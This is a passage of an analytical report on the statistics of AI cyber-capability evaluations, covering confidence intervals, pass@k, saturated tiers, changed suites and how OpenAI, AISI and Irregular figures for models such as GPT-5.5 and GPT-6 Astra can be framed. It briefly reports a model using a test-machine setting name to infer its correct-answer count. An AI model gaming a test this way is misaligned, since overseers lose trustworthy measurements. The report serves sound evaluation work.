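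Resampling the challenges as well supplies the missing term. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating models, resamples the test items, typically 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. AISI resamples both tasks and runs to estimate the uncertainty in its time horizons. An evaluator can do the same for a tier's score by drawing n challenges with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then drawing m attempts for each in the same way. This method still fails when every result is zero, because every resample is then all zeros too, so the exact limits are the better choice in that case.

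A symmetrical ± interval is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports AISI's finding that the model solved 90.5% ± 12.9% of expert tasks at least once in five attempts, an interval that extends to 103.4%. If that was 19 of 21 tasks, as the figures below suggest, the exact interval is 70% to 99%.

### How pass@k changes the gap between tiers

Allowing more attempts raises the score in every tier, but by different amounts. Suppose a model solves each high-school challenge on 60% of attempts, each collegiate challenge on 20% and each professional challenge on 5%.

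| | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| pass@5 | 99% | 67% | 23% |
| pass@12 | 100% | 93% | 46% |
| pass@50 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

At pass@1, high-school and collegiate challenges are 40 points apart, while collegiate and professional challenges are only 15 points apart. By pass@12 the first gap has shrunk to 7 points and the second has grown to 47. The model fails four out of five attempts at a collegiate challenge, but a reader would conclude from the pass@12 figures that it has mastered collegiate work and struggles only with professional challenges. At pass@50 it appears to have nearly mastered all three tiers.

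Real tiers contain a mixture of challenges, so their scores rise more slowly with extra attempts than they would if every challenge were equally likely to be solved. In AISI's expert-tier results in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5's average success rate was 66.7%. If it had that chance on every task, it would have solved more than 99% of them at least once in five attempts (pass@5), instead of 90.5%. GPT-5.4's average was 52.4% and its pass@5 was 71.4%, so GPT-5.5 led by 14 points on average success rate and 19 on pass@5.

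OpenAI still reported pass@12 from 16 attempts when it tested GPT-5.5. Pass@12 makes the scores of small tiers especially sensitive to luck. In a tier of four challenges, solving one challenge in just one of 16 attempts adds 19 points to the tier's pass@12 but less than 2 points to its average success rate.

Best-of-many figures such as pass@12 suit an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the average success rate suits one whose failed attempts have serious consequences. Best-of-many is also the more cautious choice for a company claiming that a model lacks some ability, because a single success disproves the claim. OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications through real flaws, to measure how cheaply a model can find the flaws and whether it could do so without the repeated attempts that defenders look for.

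Irregular's results for GPT-5.5 in the same card show how different an impression the two measures can give. Of 11 long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 at least once, only two more than GPT-5.4, but the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. The main improvement was in how reliably the newer model succeeded.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tier

In a spring 2026 comparison of recent models on its expert tier, AISI reported average success rates of 71.4% (±8.0) for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% (±8.7) for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeats the percentages without the ±, so its readers can't tell whether the lead of about three points is larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

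AISI's comparison lists GPT-5.4's score as 52.4% (±9.8), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card lists the same result as 52.4% ± 19.2%. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and 1.96 times 9.8 is 19.2, so AISI's ± is one standard error. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the scores were about twice as precise as they are. The 95% intervals are roughly 56% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and 52% to 86% for Mythos Preview.

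The card's figures also indicate that the tier had 21 tasks. The pass@5 scores of 90.5% and 71.4% match 19 and 15 tasks out of 21, and the published margins of error, 12.9 and 19.8 points, are what the usual formula gives for 21 tasks. The comparison must therefore have used a larger expert tier than the one in AISI's 70-task set, which has 8 tasks. With AISI's usual five attempts at each expert task, every model made 105 attempts. GPT-5.5's lead of 71.4% to 68.6% over Mythos Preview is then 75 successes to 72, a difference of three attempts.

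These figures are enough to separate the error due to luck between attempts from the error due to the choice of tasks. For GPT-5.5, the variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.714 × 0.286, or 0.204. A standard error of 8.0 points over 21 tasks implies that differences between the tasks' observed success rates account for 0.128 of this. The other 0.076 comes from attempts at the same task that ended differently. Dividing 0.076 by the 105 attempts, with a small correction for having only five per task, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3 points from luck between attempts. The choice of tasks contributes about 7 points. The two combine as squares, so the total is 8 points. The split for Mythos Preview is similar.

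Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both scores, and much of that error should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Luck between attempts doesn't cancel, and it alone gives the difference a standard error of about 4 points. If none of the error from the choice of tasks cancelled, the standard error would be about 12 points. The three-point lead is smaller than both figures, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better at expert tasks. Repeating the test on the same 21 tasks could easily reverse the order.

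AISI's other results for the two models do reverse it. Its first post on Mythos Preview gave the 73% mentioned earlier, while the GPT-5.5 card gives 66.7% for GPT-5.5, which would put Mythos Preview six points ahead. According to the card, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 that AISI had recorded on expert tasks but only the second-highest pass@1. The card also reports that AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its separate cyber tasks, but "within the margin of error".

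The evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 is much stronger. The gap in AISI's comparison is 19 points, nearly five times the standard error from luck between attempts, so GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better on these 21 tasks. It is less certain that GPT-5.5 is better on expert tasks in general. If the error from the choice of tasks didn't cancel at all between the two models, the standard error would be about 13 points and the gap could be due to chance. Results for each task would show how much of that error cancels.

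None of these calculations accounts for changes in how the test was run. The GPT-5.6 card reports AISI's expert-tier scores as 95.0% ± 9.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.0% ± 11.6% for GPT-5.5, without explaining why GPT-5.5's score rose from 71.4%. The margin for GPT-5.6 Sol fits a tier of 20 tasks, so AISI may have removed one. But removing a task that GPT-5.5 always failed would have raised its score only to 75%, so something else must have changed, or GPT-5.5 was much luckier the second time.

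### Reporting the uncertainty

A report should print counts beside percentages, such as "0 of 9 (0%)". Counts show the size of a tier and let readers catch small errors. The GPT-5.6 card gives the model's FrontierCyber scores as 12% on medium challenges and 5% on hard ones, but the full counts OpenAI printed under the chart, 10 of 77 and 4 of 67, come to 13% and 6%. For average success rates, a report should give both the number of challenges and the number of attempts at each, because 105 attempts at 21 tasks are much weaker evidence about a tier than single attempts at 105 tasks.

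The confidence interval for a tier's score should include the error from the choice of challenges. An exact or Wilson interval does this for the number of challenges solved. For an average success rate, the evaluator can resample challenges and attempts together, and switch to an exact interval if the model solved everything or nothing. The evaluator also has to state whether a ± is a standard error or a 95% interval. When two models have attempted the same challenges, an interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than one for each score.

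A report should use the same k for every tier. In the invented example above, a report that gave pass@1 for collegiate challenges and pass@12 for professional ones would show 20% and 46%, and the model would seem better at the harder tier. Different values of k can also confuse comparisons between models. On AISI's expert tier, 71.4% is both GPT-5.5's average success rate in the spring comparison and GPT-5.4's pass@5 in the GPT-5.5 card. A table that listed both numbers without their k would make the models look equally good.

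## Comparing scores after tiers are dropped or challenges replaced

Comparing a new model with an old one is even harder if the evaluator changed the test between the two evaluations. As models improve, evaluators drop easy tiers, swap in harder challenges and eventually abandon the suite. Any of these can greatly change a score even if the model stays the same.

### How OpenAI's suite changed

OpenAI's capture-the-flag suite went through all of them in little more than a year.

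| Model released | What OpenAI changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Rebuilt the suite | To add recent challenges, balance the types across tiers and remove trivial tasks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Reported only the professional tier | Rising capabilities and investment in more rigorous benchmarks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Built a new set of 63 challenges | To find ones that GPT-5.3 Codex seldom solved |
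| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Retired the suite | Saturation |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) later described the first change as removing tasks that "were trivial or failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". Removing them is sensible, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, because removing challenges that every model solves lowers every model's score. Suppose a tier of 40 includes 10 trivial challenges, and a model solves those and 10 of the others. Its score is 50% before the trivial challenges are removed and 33% afterwards.

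OpenAI still used all three tiers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In November it announced that it would focus on professional challenges. It didn't claim that models had saturated the lower tiers, and it gave no final scores for them, so readers can't tell how much information they lost. The change was easy to miss because the November card's overview renamed the test "Capture the Flag (Professional)" but still described it as covering high-school, collegiate and professional challenges. By March 2026, the description in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mentioned only the professional level.

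In September 2026, OpenAI retired the suite and CVE-Bench. It had used both to judge whether a model reached the "High" level of cyber capability, and it now rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above.

### From 27% to 76%

The most widely repeated comparison from this period comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December blog post. It reported capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* repeated them as scores on "a capture-the-flag exercise". Neither piece named a tier or mentioned that the models had 12 attempts at each challenge.

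The 76% is a pass@12 score on the professional tier, the only tier that OpenAI reported for that model. The 27% is very probably also a pass@12 score on that tier, because OpenAI used pass@12 in August and in November compared the new model's professional score with those of earlier models. But readers of the blog post have to infer this, and the August card has three tiers.

Even if both are professional scores, the test conditions changed between them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and command output can fill it during a long hacking session. With a technique called compaction, the model condenses its work so far and continues in a new window. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows, and named its improved ability to sustain work on long tasks as one of the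 main causes of its better cyber results.

Compaction can't explain the whole rise. GPT-5-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 50% without being trained for compaction, so almost half of the increase came earlier. OpenAI could have measured how much of the remaining 26 points depended on the extra context windows by also running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with only one. Irregular ran its own tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which made little use of compaction, and found the model no better than GPT-5.

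A test of what a model can do should allow compaction, because attackers can use it too, so none of this makes the 76% wrong. But readers who hear that scores nearly tripled will probably assume that only the model changed.

As with o3's results, the average success rates behind these pass@12 scores could be much lower, at about 3% and 11% if every professional challenge were equally hard. Axios did add useful context on repeated attempts by quoting OpenAI's Fouad Matin, who said that the main development was the ability to work for long periods, and that a defended network would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

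o3 scored 59% on professional challenges in April 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt the suite in July, so that score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's later scores of 27% and 76%. When OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5 in August, o3 had the highest professional score of the models tested, and OpenAI described the two as comparable on capture-the-flag challenges. If GPT-5 scored 27%, o3 scored at least that much on the new challenges, and probably not much more. GPT-5 may have been slightly worse than o3, but most of the apparent 32-point drop came from the change of suite.

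Because o3 attempted both suites, it can link them as described earlier for item response models. If o3 scored 30% on the rebuilt professional tier, its odds of success fell from 1.44 to 0.43, a factor of about 3.4. Multiplying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's odds by the same factor raises its score from 76% on the rebuilt tier to about 91% on the old one. This estimate is rough because o3's 30% is a guess and the formula is meant for single attempts. It suggests that without the rebuild, even the professional tier would have been close to saturation by November 2025.

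### Saturated tiers and tiers where every model fails

The opposite of a saturated tier is one on which every model scores zero. Scores on such a tier don't show improvement until a model first succeeds. An average that includes both kinds of tier can hide most of the progress on the tiers between them, as in this invented example.

| Tier | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| High-school | 100% | 100% |
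| Collegiate | 20% | 60% |
| Professional | 0% | 0% |
| Tier-weighted average | 40% | 53% |

The newer model solves three times as many collegiate challenges, but the average rises by only 13 points because scores on the other two of the three tiers are unchanged. If the collegiate tier held 10 of the suite's 100 challenges, the task-weighted average would rise by 4 points.

Averages can also make uneven progress look steady. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three groups of short challenges. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51%. The plain mean rises from 77% to 84%, which hides that Astra barely improved on evasion. Because Astra reached the maximum score in the other two groups, the mean may also understate its progress there.

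A suite can saturate partly because models have memorized answers. On ExploitBench, which replaced OpenAI's capture-the-flag suite among its cyber tests, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to take control. OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated the score, so it built a version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memorization doesn't explain its whole advantage.

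When every model scores zero, partial results can still show which is closest to succeeding. In April 2025, no OpenAI model could complete either of two simulated network attacks unaided, but OpenAI also recorded how many milestones each model reached. In the easier network, o4-mini reached the final flaw, which would have given it full control of the machine, but couldn't exploit it properly. OpenAI then repeated the test with hints, and every model still failed. When given part of the solution code, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini succeeded. Evaluators can use assisted runs to compare models on a tier too hard for all of them, provided they report the results separately from unassisted scores.

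Models that all score 100% may still differ in cost, as AISI found when it compared open-weight and closed models on tasks that both solved every time. Evaluators can also lower the token budget until some models fail.

### Cybench's rise to 100%

Cybench went from difficult to saturated in under two years. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%) without hints. TakeoverBench, a public tracker of AI capabilities, lists the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, but that score covers 35 of the 40 challenges.

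The five missing challenges make little difference to this comparison. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all of them, it would have scored 87.5% on the full suite, 70 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 35 challenges alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would be between 6% and 20%, depending on how many of its seven successes were among the missing five. But five missing challenges would matter a great deal if two leading models scored, say, 95% on 40 challenges and 100% on 35.

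Later models may also have scored higher partly because they saw some of the published solutions in training. Cybench also can't measure how far the best models have advanced since they saturated it. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge it attempted, but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at AISI's expert tier.

### Two expert-tier scores for Mythos Preview

AISI reported an average success rate of 73% for Mythos Preview on that tier in its first post about the model, and 68.6% in its later comparison with GPT-5.5.

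A small change to the suite could explain the difference. With five attempts at each task, 73% could be 73 successes in 100 attempts at 20 tasks, and 68.6% could be 72 successes in 105 attempts at 21 tasks. Adding one task that the model always failed would have lowered its score from 73% to 69.5%, and one more failure on another task would have lowered it to 68.6%. But 73% could also be 77 successes in 105 attempts, rounded, so AISI may have used the same 21 tasks both times.

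Luck would then be enough to explain the difference. The standard error from luck between attempts was about 3 points, as calculated earlier, so two runs of the same model on the same tasks would differ by 4.4 points or more about 30% of the time. GPT-5.5's score rose by a similar amount between its system card and AISI's comparison. A different version of Mythos Preview is a less likely cause, since a newer version would normally score higher. Different token budgets or tools could also have contributed.

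GPT-5.5 narrowly led Mythos Preview in the later comparison. A writer who doesn't notice that Mythos Preview has two scores could easily compare its 73% from the first post with GPT-5.5's 71.4% from that comparison, which would put Mythos Preview ahead. The scores that AISI published side by side are the better pair to quote.

### Whether to drop the easy tiers

There is a good case for OpenAI's decision to stop reporting its lower tiers. Its judgments about risk depended on professional challenges, and 16 attempts at every easy challenge cost money that could pay for harder ones. Easy tiers also distract readers, because a score of 95% on high-school puzzles sounds dramatic, but an official learns little from it about skilled attacks.

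But lower tiers have other uses. Readers need them to check whether scores fall as tiers rise, which they often didn't in OpenAI's early results. Lower tiers can still distinguish between small models after the largest models have saturated them. They also act as a control, because if a new model fails challenges that its predecessors solved, either the test is broken or the model is performing below its ability.

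OpenAI's biology tests show why a control is useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that OpenAI suspects is saturated. The model had refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% when refusals count as correct. Refusals could also lower scores on hard challenges, where they would be harder to recognise because readers expect models to fail.

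The best compromise is to leave saturated tiers out of the headline score and report them in a table. These tiers don't need 16 attempts per challenge. If a model solves all 30 easy challenges with one attempt at each, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 88% to 100%, which is enough to confirm that the tier is still close to saturation.

An evaluator that retires a test should publish one last set of scores on it. OpenAI did this for two biology tests in the Astra card and explained what was wrong with them. In one, some versions of the model had used the name of a setting on the test machine to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag suite without publishing a last set of scores, so Astra can't be used to compare results on that suite with results on its replacements.

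### Keeping scores comparable

The most reliable remedy is to run at least one older model on the new challenges. Irregular did this with GPT-5. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 8 of Irregular's 14 medium challenges and none of its 4 hard ones. By November the suite had grown, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and 1 of 6 hard ones. The same model's success rate had risen from 57% to 65% on medium challenges and from 0% to 17% on hard ones. Anyone who compared a model tested in November with GPT-5's August results would have mistaken this change for a difference between the models.

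Rerunning an old model is less fair if the evaluator chose the new challenges because that model failed them. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of a large pool of challenges, and their successes overlap only by chance. If the evaluator keeps only the challenges that the first model fails, the first scores 0% on the new suite and the second scores about 50%. GPT-5.3 Codex would be at a similar disadvantage on the set that OpenAI built for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the old and new suites are better compared by rerunning a model that wasn't used to select the challenges.

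Old models can also change. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. An evaluator who wants a fixed reference point should keep using the original version of a model, or use an open-weight model that nobody can alter remotely.

Another remedy is to keep a common subset of challenges in every version of the suite. For example, OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated network attacks, grew from 2 scenarios in April 2025 to 5 in August, 9 in November and 15 by March 2026. In the later versions, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The table below separates the nine older scenarios from the six newer ones in the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

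| Model | Nine older scenarios | Six newer scenarios | Published combined rate (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7 passed | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 passed | 1 of 2 reported | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7 passed | 1 passed | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 passed | 4 passed | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 passed | 3 passed | 73% |

GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 67% in December to 47% in March, even though its results on the nine older scenarios were identical in both cards. The March figure, 7 passes out of 15, counts four scenarios as failures even though OpenAI lists no GPT-5.2 result for them. GPT-5.2 passed 64% of the 11 scenarios with a result.

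Evaluators can use the older scenarios to track progress from one card to the next, but the best models now pass nearly all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more of these than GPT-5.2-Codex, but three more of the newer scenarios. Reporting both groups provides a continuous record from the older scenarios and a clearer comparison of the latest models from the newer ones. The main danger of keeping a common subset in use for longer is that its solutions have more time to leak into training data, so it should be private if possible.

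Every version of a suite also needs a date or a number. OpenAI put the dates in the name of its newer ExploitBench set, "Internal Port (June–August 2026)". It specified the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, because a later version added Linux tasks. It also disclosed a new scoring rule for ExploitBench that slightly raised scores overall.

Reports should also mention small repairs to challenges. In November 2025, OpenAI listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as partly succeeding at a Cyber Range scenario called Leaked Token. In December, OpenAI listed the same model as failing it, noting that the scenario had been faulty and now worked. Without that note, readers could not have known why the result had changed.

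The comparison that OpenAI and Axios publicised would still fit in one sentence with these details: on the professional tier of the suite rebuilt in July 2025, pass@12 rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could use up to ten context windows.

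## How the same results can sound alarming or reassuring

A writer fairly comparing two models can still choose among several accurate figures, and the choice can worry or reassure readers. In November 2025, Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 on the same 41 challenges, and OpenAI published the counts in the newer model's system card.

### One test, eight percentages

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5 |
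|---|---|---|
| Easy (18 challenges) | 17 solved, 94% | 17 solved, 94% |
| Medium (17 challenges) | 9 solved, 53% | 11 solved, 65% |
| Hard (6 challenges) | 0 solved, 0% | 1 solved, 17% |
| Task-weighted average | 63% | 71% |
| Tier-weighted average | 49% | 59% |

OpenAI also gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's average success rate in three categories: 37% on simulated network attacks, 41% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 43% on evading detection. That makes eight percentages for one model, from 0% to 94%. They support at least five headlines:

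- New model solves 63% of hacking challenges
- New model scores 49% on hacking test
- New model fails most of its hacking attempts
- New model can't solve a single hard challenge
- New model is no better at hacking than GPT-5

All five are true. The 63% is high partly because 18 of the 41 challenges are easy. The model solved 9 of the 23 medium and hard ones, or 39%. The 63% also seems to be based on counting a challenge as solved after one success in several attempts, whereas the category figures are averages over every attempt. If each challenge belongs to one category, the average success rate across the suite must be between 37% and 43%, so a typical attempt failed. The 49% is lower than the 63% because the six hard challenges count as much towards it as the 18 easy ones.

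The headline about hard challenges is based on only six of them. A model that solves up to 46% of such challenges could plausibly have failed all six.

The comparison with GPT-5 has the best support, because both models faced the same challenges. Irregular described the newer model's abilities as "similar or slightly reduced", and "similar" is the safer description. GPT-5 solved three more challenges. Even if it solved everything its successor did plus three others, the difference could be chance, because when two equally good models differ on three challenges, one of them solves all three a quarter of the time.

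Comparing the category averages with older ones can also mislead, because the set of challenges has changed. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 averaged 49% on Irregular's network attacks and 35% on its vulnerability challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 12 points lower on the first and 6 points higher on the second, but the suite had grown from 36 challenges to 41 in between, so both differences are weak evidence of a change in skill.

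### A different answer in the same document

The same system card covers the OpenAI test in which professional-tier scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Someone who read only that result would conclude that OpenAI's models had become much better at hacking in three months, while someone who read only Irregular's would conclude that they hadn't improved at all. The two tests differed in several ways.

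| | OpenAI's professional tier | Irregular's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Public | Private |
| Published figures | pass@12 from 16 attempts | Challenges solved, plus average success rates |
| Use of compaction | Up to ten context windows | Limited |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 27% to 76% | 71% to 63% |

Pass@12 can turn a small gain in reliability into a large gain in score, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by pass@1 and found that the new model did significantly better than earlier ones there too. OpenAI also lists results for both models on four Cyber Range scenarios, all of which GPT-5 failed and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed.

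OpenAI attributes the gap to compaction, which Irregular had the software to use but little time to experiment with. Compaction probably accounts for some of the gap.

Results from two other outside groups give reason to doubt that compaction explains everything. METR didn't find that the model performed significantly better on software tasks with compaction than with METR's usual setup. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reran its longest tasks with compaction and saw a slight improvement overall but worse results in some settings. These weren't hacking tests, so compaction may still matter more for capture-the-flag challenges.

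The number of turns may also matter. A turn is one exchange between the model and the test machine, such as a command and its output. Irregular allowed 50 turns per challenge when it tested GPT-5 in August. OpenAI doesn't give the limit for November.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence before a release, agreed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the "High" level. But it also recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers draw out a model's full abilities. Irregular's counts are better read as a minimum, because they come from one setup and OpenAI already had evidence that the model could do more with another.

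### How long the reassuring reading lasted

Irregular judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, citing the model's similarity to GPT-5 and its inability to solve hard challenges. It had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 in August, also citing the hard challenges.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, came out 23 days after the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table shows how Irregular's counts changed over the following months.

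| Model | Published | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 (implied) | Not given | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 14 of 17 | 5 of 5 |

The GPT-5.2 count is an inference from the GPT-5.4 card, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 solved all five hard challenges, including the only one GPT-5.2 had not solved. The hard tier had six challenges in November, so Irregular must have dropped at least one. A harder sixth challenge could have made both newer models look less impressive.

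The test conditions had also changed. Irregular gave GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns per challenge and triggered compaction every 100,000 tokens. Some of the improvement since November could therefore come from the larger budget rather than the newer model.

The model and the budget both mattered on "Spell Bound", an expert-tier challenge described in Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking*. The solver has to forge digital signatures that use an unusual kind of mathematical curve, which Irregular disguised in the source code. This requires recognising the curve, noticing that it makes the secret keys much easier to recover than they appear, and then using specialised software to recover two keys within two minutes.

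Earlier models failed at different points. Two Claude models never identified the mathematics involved. GPT-5 identified the kind of curve but concluded the calculation was infeasible. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max usually found the weakness, then struggled to install the software and ran out of its allowance. GPT-5.2 found the weakness by turn 21 and spent about 400 more turns getting the software to work. In a table of results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gets the same 0 as the Claude models, although it did the part that Irregular considers harder for a person.

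A limit of 50 turns would have stopped GPT-5.2 as well. An evaluator who kept that limit could have reported another reassuring zero.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an undated post with data up to November 2025, reports that leading models scored near zero on its hard challenges until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. At about the same time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of OpenAI's newest models, solved 0 of 6 hard challenges. Both results can be right, because the 60% is an average over the best models available at the time, from runs with different supporting software, and the challenges may not have been the same six. If the average includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's zero, other models must have scored well above 60%.

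A policymaker who read only OpenAI's card in November would have thought that hard challenges were still out of reach for AI. The count was accurate for that model in that setup, but the policymaker probably wanted to know about AI models in general, and by then hard challenges were no longer out of reach.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly saturated the firm's single-task challenges, even the hard ones, while no model had solved any of its new multi-stage scenarios. The second finding was reassuring and true at the time, but it too was out of date within months. GPT-5.2-Codex didn't complete any scenarios either, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. By March 2026, however, GPT-5.4 had solved 5 of 11, and in September GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10.

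### A low score and a "Critical" rating

FrontierCyber is the hardest of Irregular's tests, and even the low percentages it produces can be alarming. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that each challenge gives the model a real system, such as a phone or a database server, and a goal, such as reading the owner's messages. A hidden flag or similar marker proves that the model reached the goal.

Because Irregular plants no flaws, it can't know in advance how hard a challenge is. It predicts the difficulty from things like how complex the system is, how closely other researchers have examined it and how strong its defences are. It then sorts the challenges into tiers, with Elite at the top.

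In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular gives the rates for the other tiers.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

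The same results could be reported as alarming, because Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, or as reassuring, because it failed 62% of the challenges, including every Elite one. The Elite result is weak evidence, though, because with only seven challenges the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate extends to 41%, slightly above Astra's score on the Hard tier.

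The Elite label is also a prediction of difficulty, and the predictions for the lower tiers didn't match these models' results well. Sol's scores rise slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular advises judging a model by its results across the whole suite, because the predicted difficulty of any one challenge may be wrong.

Comparing scores from different versions of the suite could make the jump look even bigger. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, but it scored 15% on a later version with different challenges. Astra scored 38% on that later version, which would look like a fourfold improvement if compared with Sol's earlier 10%. Even unchanged challenges can become easier as researchers publish flaws in the systems involved. Irregular therefore compares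 models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time.

The percentages also don't show what a success means. Solving a FrontierCyber challenge means breaking into a current, widely used system under test conditions. Astra's successes included attacks through zero-days, flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of these flaws let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database system without logging in, and finding a single flaw like that could matter more than fifty failures on other challenges.

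Some of the successes were less serious than they sound. For one browser attack, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

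The evidence closest to the first condition came from OpenAI's experts, who had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the runs for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. It took control of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

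Another OpenAI test points towards a high rating. OpenAI gave the models 22 capture-the-flag-style challenges based on real software, 21 of which involved zero-days. Sol solved 1 and Astra solved 10, or 45%, which would look mediocre on an ordinary capture-the-flag suite.

The expert-led attacks are a better basis for the rating than any percentage, because the threshold concerns what a model can do. A successful attack on a well-defended browser proves an ability, even if seven attempts on other targets failed. A critic could still object that the definition refers to "many" systems, while OpenAI describes only two such attacks in detail. The other zero-days partly answer this objection, although some of their targets were less well defended.

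The July 2026 decision on GPT-5.6 Sol fits the same reasoning. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's newest capture-the-flag set, but OpenAI rated it "High" rather than "Critical" because Sol couldn't produce a complete, severe attack on well-defended software. Sol therefore got a lower risk rating than a model that scored 38% on a different test, and readers who saw only the two percentages would have ranked the dangers in the wrong order.

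### AISI's two headlines

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI summarised its cyber results with two findings. Models could complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI had also tested, in 2025, the first model able to complete expert-level tasks.

The apprentice figure is an average success rate for the best models, while the expert finding shows only that a model succeeded at least once. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model, which gives a model many chances to record a first success. If the expert tier had eight tasks and a model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have a 55% chance of solving at least one task over its 80 attempts.

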